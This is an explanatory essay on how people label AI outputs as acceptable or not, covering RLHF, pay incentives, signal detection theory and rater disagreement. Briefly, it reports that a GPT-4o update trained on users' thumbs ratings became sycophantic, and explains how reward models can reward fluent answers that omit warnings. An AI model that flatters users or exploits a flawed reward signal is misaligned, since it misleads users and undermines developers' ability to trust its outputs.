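# Getting honest approve-or-reject judgements from people who evaluate AI outputs

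## What an approve-or-reject label is meant to record

Companies that build AI models ask people to read the models' outputs and mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable. Some of these people are paid, while others are ordinary users who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply. Each mark is a label, which developers use to train and test models. The evaluator is the person who judges the output, and the requester is the organisation that collects the labels and sets the task and the pay. The requester has to infer what the evaluator thought from a single word, "approve" or "reject", and an evaluator can choose "approve" after reading the output carefully or without reading it at all.

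### Who labels, and what they see

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They see the user's prompt without the username, and sometimes a summary of the user's earlier requests. They write down what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies, consulting an instruction guide. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document saying that more than ten thousand contractors work on such projects. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Casilli, quotes the newspaper's account of thousands of raters who work for Google through an outside firm. One rater described pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each. Other evaluators are freelancers. Nieman Lab interviewed a journalist who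 rates anonymised chatbot conversations against a rubric (a list of criteria) on the gig platform Outlier, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour.

Researchers who need labels for a test often recruit crowd workers, who pick up small tasks online, and add a few experts. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural chatbot replies sound in 47 languages, had three annotators per language from an outside vendor, plus one hired expert in each of 43 languages, whose labels served as the reference. The time evaluators spend varies widely. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a paper on machine translation, experts took a median of 14 minutes per segment of text and less specialised in-house assessors took 5. An earlier translation campaign had reported about 68 seconds. The procedures differed, so care alone does not explain the gap.

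Ordinary users rate replies for free, but few of them bother. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for programmers over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. The users who give ratings are also not a random sample, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) gives figures that show how much this can matter. Suppose 5% of replies get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. This could mean that 30% of all replies are good and that satisfied and dissatisfied users give ratings about equally often, or that 70% are good and dissatisfied users give ratings nearly five times as often as satisfied ones.

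### What the labels are for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and estimates, as a score, how much people would like the output. Finally, they have the language model write many outputs, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Having people judge every output from this last step would be too expensive, so developers rely on the reward model, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls a proxy. The reward model will also reproduce any mistakes the evaluators made regularly.

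Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which the evaluator picks the better of two outputs. They can also train it on approve-or-reject labels, so that its score estimates the chance of approval. Or they can leave out the reward model and train the language model on the labels directly, as *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did with outputs marked desirable or undesirable.

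Labels from users can change a model's behaviour considerably, though their effect is hard to isolate. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes in combination, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

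Two other uses need no reward model. One is the safety filter, a program that detects harmful text. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* describes how OpenAI fed such a detector examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse that outsourced workers had labelled. The other is testing. HealthBench, a set of health questions for chatbots, includes physicians' judgements of whether a reply meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements from 186 physicians.

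RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's pretraining on text. Lambert discusses it alongside a newer method for problems whose answers a program can verify, such as many in mathematics. Human labels matter most for other problems, where no program can determine whether an answer is good enough.

Requesters have practical reasons to ask for a bare yes or no. The evaluator reads one output, rather than the two a comparison requires, and answers with a single click. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such data is more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. It also has the same form as the thumbs data that products already gather, which *UXBench* (2026) gives as a reason to use binary judgements. *UXBench* adds that finer scales are harder to calibrate, since one evaluator's 4 out of 7 may be another's 5. When the project offered a neutral option,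 the judges put many difficult bad cases there. Those judges were AI models predicting users' reactions, so people may not do the same.

### From output to label to model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back. The reply gives a correct dose, recommends taking it with food and explains when to see a doctor. But it leaves out the warning that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take blood thinners. Under the requester's instructions, an answer about a medicine is acceptable only if it includes the serious warnings, so this one is unacceptable, although nearly everything in it is right.

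Omissions of this sort are common in AI medical advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on cases that general physicians had referred to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed.

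An evaluator who receives the ibuprofen answer reads it, perhaps looks up the drug, and forms a quality judgement, which is a private, graded view of how good the answer is, such as 7 out of 10. The evaluator then compares that judgement with a bar, the level above which they approve, and reports a label. The mathematics of the bar explains why two people with the same judgement can give opposite labels. The label doesn't include the grade, so the requester receives the same "reject" for an answer that lacks one warning and an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose.

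The requester next combines labels from several evaluators, often by majority vote. If two of three evaluators miss the omission, the recorded label is "approve", and the data no longer show that the third noticed it. The developer then trains a reward model on the combined labels. A single wrong label among thousands has little effect. But if evaluators tend to miss omissions, the reward model will give high scores to fluent answers that lack warnings, and training will produce more of them.

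### Four ways the label can go wrong

The evaluator may be unable to see the fault. Someone who has never heard of the interaction with blood thinners reads the answer carefully, finds it clear and sensible, and approves it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public medical answers without telling them the source. Some answers came from doctors and others from a language model, whose answers physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The study used an older model and asked for ratings on a five-point scale, but a better model does not give readers the medical knowledge they lack, and its remaining errors may well be harder to spot.

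A second evaluator may see the omission but apply a different bar, approving the answer because the leaflet in the packet covers bleeding. A stricter colleague with the same view of the answer's quality would reject it. Even professionals often disagree. In the HealthBench data, physicians split on 22.5% of cases, mostly borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in labels to consistent differences between physicians, such as some being stricter overall, so we should not assume that each evaluator applies one fixed bar to every case.

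Some evaluators click "approve" after a few seconds without looking at the output, or paste the task into another chatbot. One OpenAI contractor told Cox they saw colleagues use AI "all the time", and others confirmed that firms had dismissed people for it. Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, admitted that they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random. These accounts come from a handful of anonymous interviews, so they establish that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

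Finally, an evaluator may examine an output, form a view, and report a different one. The contractor who chose at random also sometimes picked the worst output on purpose to sabotage the training. Most motives are probably more ordinary. For example, an evaluator who notices the missing warning may still approve the output because they expect their colleagues to approve it and fear that a supervisor will mistake disagreement for carelessness.

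Better pay can persuade evaluators to examine an output carefully and report what they think, but it does much less to help someone who knows nothing about blood thinners judge an answer about them.

### Sincere, correct and informative labels

A label is sincere if the evaluator is reporting whether they believe the output meets the requester's standard, and correct if it matches whether the output is actually acceptable. An evaluator who knows that the instructions demand warnings, but approves the ibuprofen answer anyway because they find the demand fussy, is not giving a sincere label in this sense, even if they feel they are being candid. An evaluator who has misread the instructions is a harder case, because they mean to comply but are applying a different standard.

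Whether labels are informative depends on how a person labels across many outputs. An evaluator's labels are informative if the chance that they approve differs between acceptable and unacceptable outputs:

P(approve | acceptable) ≠ P(approve | unacceptable)

Someone who approves 90% of acceptable answers and 40% of unacceptable ones makes plenty of mistakes, yet each of their labels shifts the odds. Someone who approves 80% of both tells the requester nothing. The three properties come apart in the ibuprofen case, where the correct label is "reject":

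| Evaluator | Label | Sincere? | Correct? | Are their labels informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the interaction and notices the gap | Reject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads carefully but has never heard of the interaction | Approve | Yes | No | Yes, if they catch other faults |
| Rejects everything without reading | Reject | No, they have no judgement to report | Yes | No |
| Notices the gap but reverses every label on purpose | Approve | No | No | Yes |

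Checking labels one at a time makes it hard to spot the evaluator who rejects everything, because on this answer that evaluator looks as good as the expert. The saboteur's labels contain as much information as the expert's, but a requester can't use that information without knowing which evaluators reverse their labels.

### What it means to pay for sincerity

A payment scheme rewards sincerity when an evaluator expects to earn more by reporting their own judgement than by reporting the opposite. A flat fee per label does not, because it pays the same for either answer. Since reading takes time, a flat fee also lets the evaluator who never reads earn the most per hour. A scheme must therefore also make the extra pay an evaluator can expect from reading worth more to them than the time and effort it takes. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with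 Golden Questions*, describe the situation as a contract between a company and a worker whose effort the company cannot observe. The worker weighs the value of the pay against the effort, and the company can influence that choice only through the terms it offers.

Suppose the requester knows the correct label and pays a bonus for matching it. An evaluator who has read the ibuprofen answer and thinks it 80% likely to be unacceptable has an 80% chance of the bonus if they reject it and a 20% chance if they approve it, so they do better by giving their honest judgement. Getting them to read carefully takes a larger bonus. If 70% of outputs are acceptable, an evaluator who approves everything already wins the bonus 70% of the time. If careful reading raises that to 90% and takes five minutes, it costs someone who could earn $18 an hour elsewhere $1.50 and improves their chances by 20 percentage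 points. The bonus would have to exceed $7.50 per label to make the reading worthwhile. Requesters can offer less if a wrong answer puts more than its own bonus at risk. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) hid questions with known answers among its crowd workers' tasks, at a rate of 5 to 10%, and rejected any submission that failed them.

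All of this assumes that a correct label exists and that the requester has it. For most outputs the requester has no such label, which is why it needs the evaluator. Liu and colleagues contrast language tasks with older image-labelling work, where each picture has a correct label. People can disagree about a chatbot's answer for good reasons, so an unusual label is weak evidence of laziness. The requester also can't wait to see how the trained model turns out and pay evaluators accordingly, because the training data mixes labels from many people with material from other sources, some of it written by AI.

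The requester can still compare evaluators with each other and base each one's pay on the comparison, a method researchers call "peer prediction". The simplest version pays for agreement. But an evaluator of the ibuprofen answer who knows about blood thinners, and suspects that the other two do not, can expect them to approve it and will earn more by approving it too. Economists and computer scientists have designed subtler formulas, largely to remove that incentive to approve.

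## How a graded judgement becomes a yes or a no

An evaluator has to turn a graded impression of an output into "approve" or "reject". The standard model of how people do this is signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a person on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, sees a faint outline, and must decide whether someone is coming. Researchers have since applied the same mathematics to baggage screening and mammograms. An evaluator looking for a fault in a chatbot's answer also has imperfect evidence and must decide yes or no.

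### Two overlapping groups and a cut-off

Suppose an evaluator reads an output and forms an overall impression of how faulty it is, which we can write as a number, x. The better the output seems, the lower x is. Unacceptable outputs get a higher x on average, but the impressions are noisy. A tired evaluator may think the ibuprofen answer without its bleeding warning is fine, then doubt it the next morning. Some acceptable answers are so clumsily written that they look worse than they are.

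The theory assumes that impressions of acceptable and unacceptable outputs each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread. Perceived faultiness has no natural unit, so we can set the mean for acceptable outputs to 0 and both standard deviations to 1. The mean for unacceptable outputs is then called d′ ("d-prime").

This number measures sensitivity. An evaluator with d′ = 0 cannot tell the two groups apart. If we gave an evaluator with d′ = 1.5 one acceptable and one unacceptable output, picked at random, the unacceptable one would seem the faultier about 86% of the time. With d′ = 3 that rises to 98%. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the share of sick patients a test detects, which is a different quantity.)

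The evaluator rejects an output when x is above a cut-off, k. A high k is the same thing as a low bar, since the output must look very faulty before the evaluator rejects it. The two error rates follow directly:

false rejection rate = 1 − Φ(k)

false approval rate = Φ(k − d′)

Here Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. Raising the cut-off reduces false rejections and increases false approvals, but does not change d′. The evaluator can reduce both kinds of error at once only by getting better at telling the outputs apart.

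### Computing sensitivity and strictness from errors

A requester who knows the correct labels for a set of outputs can run these formulas backwards. Write z(p) for the point on the standard bell curve with a share p below it. Then:

k = −z(false rejection rate)

d′ = −z(false rejection rate) − z(false approval rate)

Researchers often prefer to measure the cut-off from the midpoint between the two groups, and call the result the criterion, c:

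c = k − d′/2 = ½ [z(false approval rate) − z(false rejection rate)]

When c is 0, the evaluator makes both errors at the same rate. The evaluator is lenient if c is positive and strict if it is negative. Notation varies between papers, and Landy uses c for what is k here.

In an example adapted from Landy, an evaluator rejects 47 of 60 unacceptable outputs and 21 of 60 acceptable ones. The false approval rate is 22% and the false rejection rate is 35%, which gives d′ = 1.17, k = 0.39 and c = −0.20. This evaluator has moderate sensitivity and is slightly strict.

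The calculation needs known-answer questions of both kinds, some that should be approved and some that should be rejected. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues use the same model in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) to design tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. They include true but surprising statements alongside false ones, because an overly suspicious person would score well on a test that counted only the errors caught. They also use the standard correction of adding half an item to each count, since someone who made no false rejections would otherwise have an infinite k.

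That correction doesn't help much when faulty items are scarce. If 50 known-answer questions include only five unacceptable outputs, catching four instead of three raises the estimate of d′ by almost half a unit. This is why Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity across several tests.

### Where the cut-off should go

So far k could be anywhere. To find the best place for it, suppose the evaluator knows how common unacceptable outputs are and what each kind of mistake costs. Let S_A be what is at stake on an acceptable output, meaning how much better it is to approve it than to reject it. Let S_U be what is at stake on an unacceptable one, or how much better it is to reject it than to approve it. With an impression x in mind, the evaluator does better to reject if

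P(unacceptable | x) × S_U > P(acceptable | x) × S_A

By Bayes' rule, the chance that the output belongs to a group is proportional to the size of the group multiplied by the height of its bell curve at x. Writing f for that height and rearranging, the evaluator should reject if

f(x | unacceptable) / f(x | acceptable) > β

where β = [P(acceptable) / P(unacceptable)] × [S_A / S_U]

So β is the odds that an output is acceptable, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes. For two bell curves with the same spread, the left-hand side equals exp(d′x − d′²/2). It rises steadily with x, so a single cut-off is enough. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

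k = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the groups. The second raises the cut-off when unacceptable outputs are rare or false rejections do serious harm, and lowers it in the opposite cases.

Suppose an evaluator with d′ = 1.5 labels 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are unacceptable, and the stakes are equal. The odds that an output is acceptable are 9 to 1, so β = 9 and k = 0.75 + 2.20/1.5, or about 2.2. With that cut-off, the evaluator rejects only 12 of the 900 acceptable outputs but approves 76 of the 100 unacceptable ones. Overall accuracy is about 91%, compared with 90% for approving everything without reading it.

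The best policy lets three-quarters of the bad outputs through. Bad outputs are rare, so wrongly rejecting even a modest share of the good ones adds more mistakes than catching more bad ones prevents. With the cut-off at the midpoint, where β = 1 and both error rates are about 23%, the evaluator would catch 77 of the bad outputs instead of 24, but would also reject 204 good ones, and accuracy would fall to 77%.

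Equal stakes are often the wrong assumption, though. A missing warning about bleeding could put someone in hospital, whereas rejecting a sound answer loses one training example. Keeping the same evaluator and the same outputs, the best cut-off changes with the stakes as follows:

| Stakes on an unacceptable output, relative to an acceptable one | Best k | Unacceptable outputs approved | Acceptable outputs rejected | All outputs approved |
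|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.21 | 76% | 1% | 96% |
| 9 times as high | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 72% |
| 20 times as high | 0.22 | 10% | 41% | 54% |

### High approval rates without dishonesty

An evaluator who approves 96% of outputs, including most of the bad ones, may be reading them all and trying to do the job well, even if the requester suspects otherwise. As the table shows, an evaluator with this sensitivity should approve 96% if the requester asked for accuracy and treats all mistakes alike. A payment scheme that counts all mistakes alike creates the same incentive.

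Each cut-off also corresponds to a different question. If approving an unacceptable output is as bad as rejecting an acceptable one, the best policy is to reject an output when it is more likely than not to be unacceptable. If it is nine times as bad, the best policy is to reject when the chance reaches 10%. An evaluator who thinks an answer is 30% likely to be unacceptable should therefore approve it under the first policy and reject it under the second. Either label is sincere if it answers the question the requester asked, but many guidelines don't say how much doubt should lead to a rejection, so the evaluator has to guess how bad each mistake would be.

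Low sensitivity strengthens the case for approval, because the second term of the formula has d′ in its denominator. With d′ = 0.5, 10% unacceptable outputs and equal stakes, the best cut-off is about 4.6, and the evaluator rejects fewer than one unacceptable output in 50,000. A conscientious person who knows that they are a poor judge of these answers will therefore produce almost the same labels as someone who approves every answer without opening it.

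Even the better evaluator, with d′ = 1.5, has little incentive to read, because reading raises accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points over approving everything. A bonus of about $128 per correct label would be needed to make five minutes of reading worthwhile, compared with $7.50 in the earlier example.

Landy reports that when one answer becomes more common or more valuable, people in detection experiments typically move their cut-off in the right direction, but not as far as the best cut-off. This can leave them worse off than if they had given the same answer every time without looking. In our example, an evaluator who moves halfway from the midpoint to the best cut-off approves about half of the unacceptable outputs, rejects 7% of the acceptable ones and is right 89% of the time, slightly less often than someone who approves everything. Most of those experiments used simple perceptual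 tasks, so people who judge text may fall short by a different amount.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's labels what stakes would make them sensible. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe doing this at Facebook, in the related setting of content moderation. Paid labellers decided whether posts broke the platform's rules, and for some of the posts the team also obtained an expert's ruling. From the labellers' two error rates the team could compute d′ and k, and from those the implied ratio of costs:

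S_U / S_A = [P(acceptable) / P(unacceptable)] × exp(d′²/2 − k·d′)

In our example, an evaluator with a cut-off of 0.75 behaves as if false approvals were nine times as bad as false rejections. The team wanted to know whether labellers applied the same implied standard to posts from different groups of users. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether labellers think about how bad each error is. But an evaluator who underestimates how rare bad outputs are, or who moves the cut-off too little, will get a ratio that reflects the misjudgement, so the ratio isn't a reliable record of what an evaluator cares about.

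### Quality and strictness in the same number

Suppose two evaluators both have d′ = 1.5 and form exactly the same impression of every output, but one uses a cut-off of 0.75 and the other 2.21. They will give opposite labels to every output whose perceived faultiness falls between those numbers, which is 21% of the acceptable outputs and 54% of the unacceptable ones. If 10% of outputs are unacceptable, they will disagree on about a quarter of all outputs. The evaluators differ only in how much doubt they tolerate, but a requester looking at the labels would conclude that they have very different views of quality.

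Real disagreement can have other sources, as it mostly did among the HealthBench physicians, and the labels alone don't show which is at work.

An approval rate has the same ambiguity. If a share π of outputs is unacceptable, then

approval rate = (1 − π) × Φ(k) + π × Φ(k − d′)

The requester observes only the approval rate, and doesn't know the share of unacceptable outputs, d′ or the evaluator's cut-off. Even if d′ is fixed at 1.5, an approval rate of 72% could come from a model whose outputs are 10% unacceptable and an evaluator with a cut-off of 0.75, or from a model whose outputs are 30% unacceptable and an evaluator with a cut-off of 1.14.

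The ambiguity can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a company gives the better of these two models to the strict evaluator, and the worse one to the evaluator with a cut-off of 2.21. The better model gets 72% approval and the worse one gets 92%, although the strict evaluator would have approved only 61% of the worse model's outputs. Approval rates are comparable only if the evaluators applied the same cut-off to both sets of outputs, and giving them the same written guidelines doesn't ensure that.

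To separate an evaluator's bar for approval from the quality of the outputs, the requester needs a different kind of data, such as answers to known-answer questions, or several evaluators' labels on the same outputs together with a statistical model that estimates bar and quality separately. Collecting more labels of the same kind only measures the approval rate more precisely.

Accuracy can also hide a change in the threshold for saying yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of words contained a given theme. An AI's recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they required before saying yes, but did not significantly change their accuracy or sensitivity. In a more extreme case, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, with or without an account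 of how another model had supposedly checked them. The reviewers caught over 99% of the planted errors whether the account was short, long or absent. But as it became more detailed, one reviewer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, even though the recommendations and the evidence stayed the same. Anyone who saw only that reviewer's rejection rate would have thought that the recommendations had got much worse. Two of the five models hardly changed, and people might react differently.

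### Applying the theory to the oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for studying people who oversee AI in high-risk settings. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They separate the overseer's sensitivity from response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence. They also give examples of how features of the task, the AI system and the person might affect each.

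The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. An evaluator who can't tell that a warning is missing needs medical knowledge, or time to look things up. Telling them to be stricter will make them reject more answers, good and bad alike. For an evaluator who noticed the omission but approved the answer anyway, clearer instructions about the stakes may be enough.

Langer and colleagues consider the theory straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs. For unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, discusses an example that Langer and colleagues also use. An AI system choosing candidates for job interviews picks 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a difference of one person if ten women and ten men apply. The women's rate is three-quarters of the men's, which counts as evidence of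 unfairness under a minimum selection rate set by the system's provider. It is often still up to the overseer or a supervisor whether to call the result unfair.

The difficulty in this example is agreeing on which outputs are unacceptable, not perceiving what they are like, since the overseer knows both rates exactly. Without that agreement, there are no false approvals to count and d′ has no definite value. Many labels on chatbot answers have this problem to some degree. Two evaluators may agree that a reply to a grieving user is blunt but disagree about whether bluntness makes it unacceptable. A requester can settle the matter by having an expert label the outputs and treating those labels as correct. The resulting d′ measures how well evaluators reproduce that expert's standard.

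A difference in standards can also look like a difference in strictness. If an evaluator sees every output as half a unit more faulty than a colleague does, their labels look the same as if they saw what the colleague sees and used a cut-off half a unit lower. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, encountered this problem in five studies where participants looked for gender discrimination in decisions about pay raises. Participants learned a rule for who deserved a raise, then flagged decisions that seemed biased. They suspected discrimination more readily when an employee was refused a raise than when an employee was granted one, and in the analysis this appeared mostly as a shift of the criterion. A further study traced the shift to what participants considered a fair standard for the decision. This happened even though they had learned an explicit rule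 beforehand, and many evaluators of chatbot answers are not given one.

### Faults of many kinds

A single scale of faultiness is also a simplification. An evaluator might catch 98% of the answers that state a wrong dose but only 30% of those that omit a warning. If the test set contains both faults in equal numbers and the evaluator wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable answers, d′ is 1.64. If the next version of the model only omits warnings, the same evaluator's d′ drops to 0.76. Sensitivity depends on both the evaluator and the outputs, so a requester who measures it on easy faults will overestimate how well the evaluator detects hard ones.

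Obviously acceptable outputs also distort the figures. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a post saying "Happy birthday!", which no labeller would take for bullying. Suppose half of the acceptable outputs in a test are that obvious, and our evaluator with d′ = 1.5 and a cut-off of 0.75 takes it. The false rejection rate halves, and the formulas now give d′ = 1.96 and a lenient criterion of 0.23, although the evaluator is judging the same way as before. The two-curve model cannot represent a mixture of obviously good, obviously bad and truly ambiguous items, and Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that it will estimate the implied threshold wrongly in such cases. They kept the simpler model so that they could apply it to many labelling tasks.

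One common refinement lets the acceptable and unacceptable groups differ in spread. This suits AI outputs because unacceptable answers can range from missing one sentence to recommending ten times the safe dose, while acceptable answers are probably more alike. But it adds a third quantity to estimate, and one evaluator's approve-or-reject labels yield only two error rates. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes the usual solution, which is to collect confidence ratings and treat each level of confidence as a separate cut-off. These ratings recover part of the grade that the yes-or-no format discards.

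Bakalar and colleagues note that a low d′ may mean that the task is difficult, or that labellers are rushing and don't mind making mistakes. Someone who skims every answer and approves the ones that look tidy will have a low d′ and an unremarkable criterion, like a careful novice. Recording how long each decision takes might help to tell the two apart, and the team mentions an extension of the theory that includes decision time.

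The theory also assumes that the evaluator already knows what they are looking for. In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022) studied people who labelled social media posts during natural disasters. The researchers accept sensitivity and criterion as a basic description of the task, but argue that it leaves out much of what happens in conceptual judgements. Some labelling errors were mistakes, made before the person had properly grasped the category. Others were slips, where the person understood the category but still gave the wrong label, for example because they had just seen a run of posts of another kind. The two look the same in the data, but more examples of the category can correct a mistake and are unlikely to prevent a slip.

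## Why sincere evaluators disagree with each other and with themselves

The model so far has one evaluator with one cut-off. To describe several people who label the same outputs, some of them more than once, we need a few more terms. Suppose evaluator i rejects output j on occasion t when

q_j + v_ij + e_ijt > k_i

Here q_j is how faulty the output seems to evaluators on average, and k_i is this evaluator's cut-off. The term v_ij is how much worse the output seems to this evaluator than to the average evaluator, leaving aside this evaluator's overall strictness. Someone who hates flattery, for instance, has a high v for flattering replies. The last term, e_ijt, covers whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness or the answer the evaluator has just read.

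Two evaluators can sincerely give the same output opposite labels because one is stricter overall, because they object to different things, or because one of them would have judged it differently on another day. A requester can measure strictness by comparing evaluators' rejection rates on the same outputs, and variation between occasions by mixing in outputs that an evaluator has already labelled. Any remaining disagreement is a difference in what people object to.

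### Strict overall, or strict about different things

Evaluators can reject outputs at very different rates. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five people judged 30 outputs of an AI system on several dimensions. On scope adherence, the number of outputs each person marked "Below Target" ranged from 1 to 13. The paper attributes this to different interpretations of the rubric, so an apparent difference in strictness was again a difference in standards.

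*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) has data that help to separate strictness from taste. Researchers in natural language processing read sentences containing "rather than" from papers in their field, and marked each use as annoying or legitimate, or said they were unsure. This task is related to approving a chatbot's answer but differs from it, because the researchers were judging style in research papers, some of them probably written with AI help. Three readers labelled the same 50 sentences and marked 4, 1 and 35 of them as annoying, so the third evidently had a much lower tolerance.

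Two of the readers labelled about a thousand sentences each. One found 91 annoying and the other 66, but only 19 sentences annoyed both. Random marking at those rates would give an overlap of about six, so the readers had something in common, but they mostly objected to different sentences. The second reader wasn't simply harder to annoy, because then all 66 would have been among the first reader's 91. Random variation could also produce some of the mismatch, but each reader agreed with their own earlier labels about what was annoying far more than with the other reader's.

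Strictness explained little of the HealthBench physicians' disagreement either. A requester who knows that one evaluator rejects twice as often as another can adjust for it, but that adjustment can't correct the data when two evaluators reject equally often but reject different outputs.

Careful evaluators can also disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were. To check that they were paying attention, the researchers included pairs of identical responses, which received the maximum score in 31 of 32 judgements. The raters were also consistent when the same pair came up again much later in reverse order. Yet the correlation between different raters' scores was 0.69 for similarity of form and only 0.45 for similarity of meaning, which requires interpretation to judge.

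### The same output judged twice

The chance that an evaluator repeats a label depends on how close the output is to their cut-off. Suppose the occasional variation e follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the output typically strikes the evaluator as m above the cut-off. They reject it with probability p = Φ(m/s), and give the same label on two independent occasions with probability

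p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose an evaluator judges the same output twice, and their impression of its quality varies each time with independent, normally distributed noise. The chance that they give the same verdict both times is 50% if the output is exactly at the cut-off, 73% if it is one standard deviation of that noise away, and 96% if it is two away. We should therefore expect people to contradict themselves fairly often on borderline outputs and rarely on clear ones.

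*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their own pairwise judgements. Ten people chose between two chatbot replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 cases. They kept their first choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance. The researchers responded by using only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. A similar filter is harder to justify for approve-or-reject labels, because borderline outputs show where evaluators set the threshold for approval.

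Zamaraeva and colleagues hid 80 repeated sentences among each main reader's items. The first reader kept the same label on 61 of them and the second on 67. Most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Only seven of the first reader's changes and two of the second's were into or out of "annoying".

Percentages like these are easy to misread when rejections are rare. Someone who rejected a random tenth of the outputs each time, without reading any, would repeat 82% of their labels, because most outputs would be approved both times. Agreement between people has the same problem. The two main readers gave the same label to 74% of the sentences, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.18. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and is 1 for perfect agreement. For repeat tests, the share of an evaluator's rejections that they would make again is more useful.

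People can even agree with each other more than with their past selves. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) had raters score the subjectivity of 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of the raters scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier scores at 0.58 and 0.42, while the two sets of new scores correlated with each other at 0.68. Both raters recognised some texts, but neither remembered the scores they had given.

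Part of this comes from how the researchers chose the texts. They selected 220 of the 250 because one rater's score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. This method picks up many first scores that were flukes and tend not to recur, so the correlations understate how consistent the raters were on ordinary texts. The correlations also suggest that some of the largest disagreements came from the circumstances of a particular rating, and would have shrunk if someone had asked again. The raters had little sense of which texts these were, since their stated confidence was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed.

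### When bad outputs become rare

As a model improves, its evaluators see fewer bad outputs, which can change how bad an output must be for them to reject it. Psychologists have found that when something becomes rarer, people's threshold for identifying it can shift in either direction.

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in about half of the images with one where they were rare, mostly 2–5%. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more of them. This criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations (g = −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46; the sign is negative because the calculation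 subtracts the rare condition from the common one). Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly (g = 0.13, from −0.11 to 0.37).

The shift was about one standard deviation larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they were right, although the interval around that estimate is wide (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant confirmation that an image contains no target teaches people how rare targets are.

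The average shift is probably an overestimate. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction looks more secure, because the range that Caruso and colleagues predict for future studies, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely below zero.

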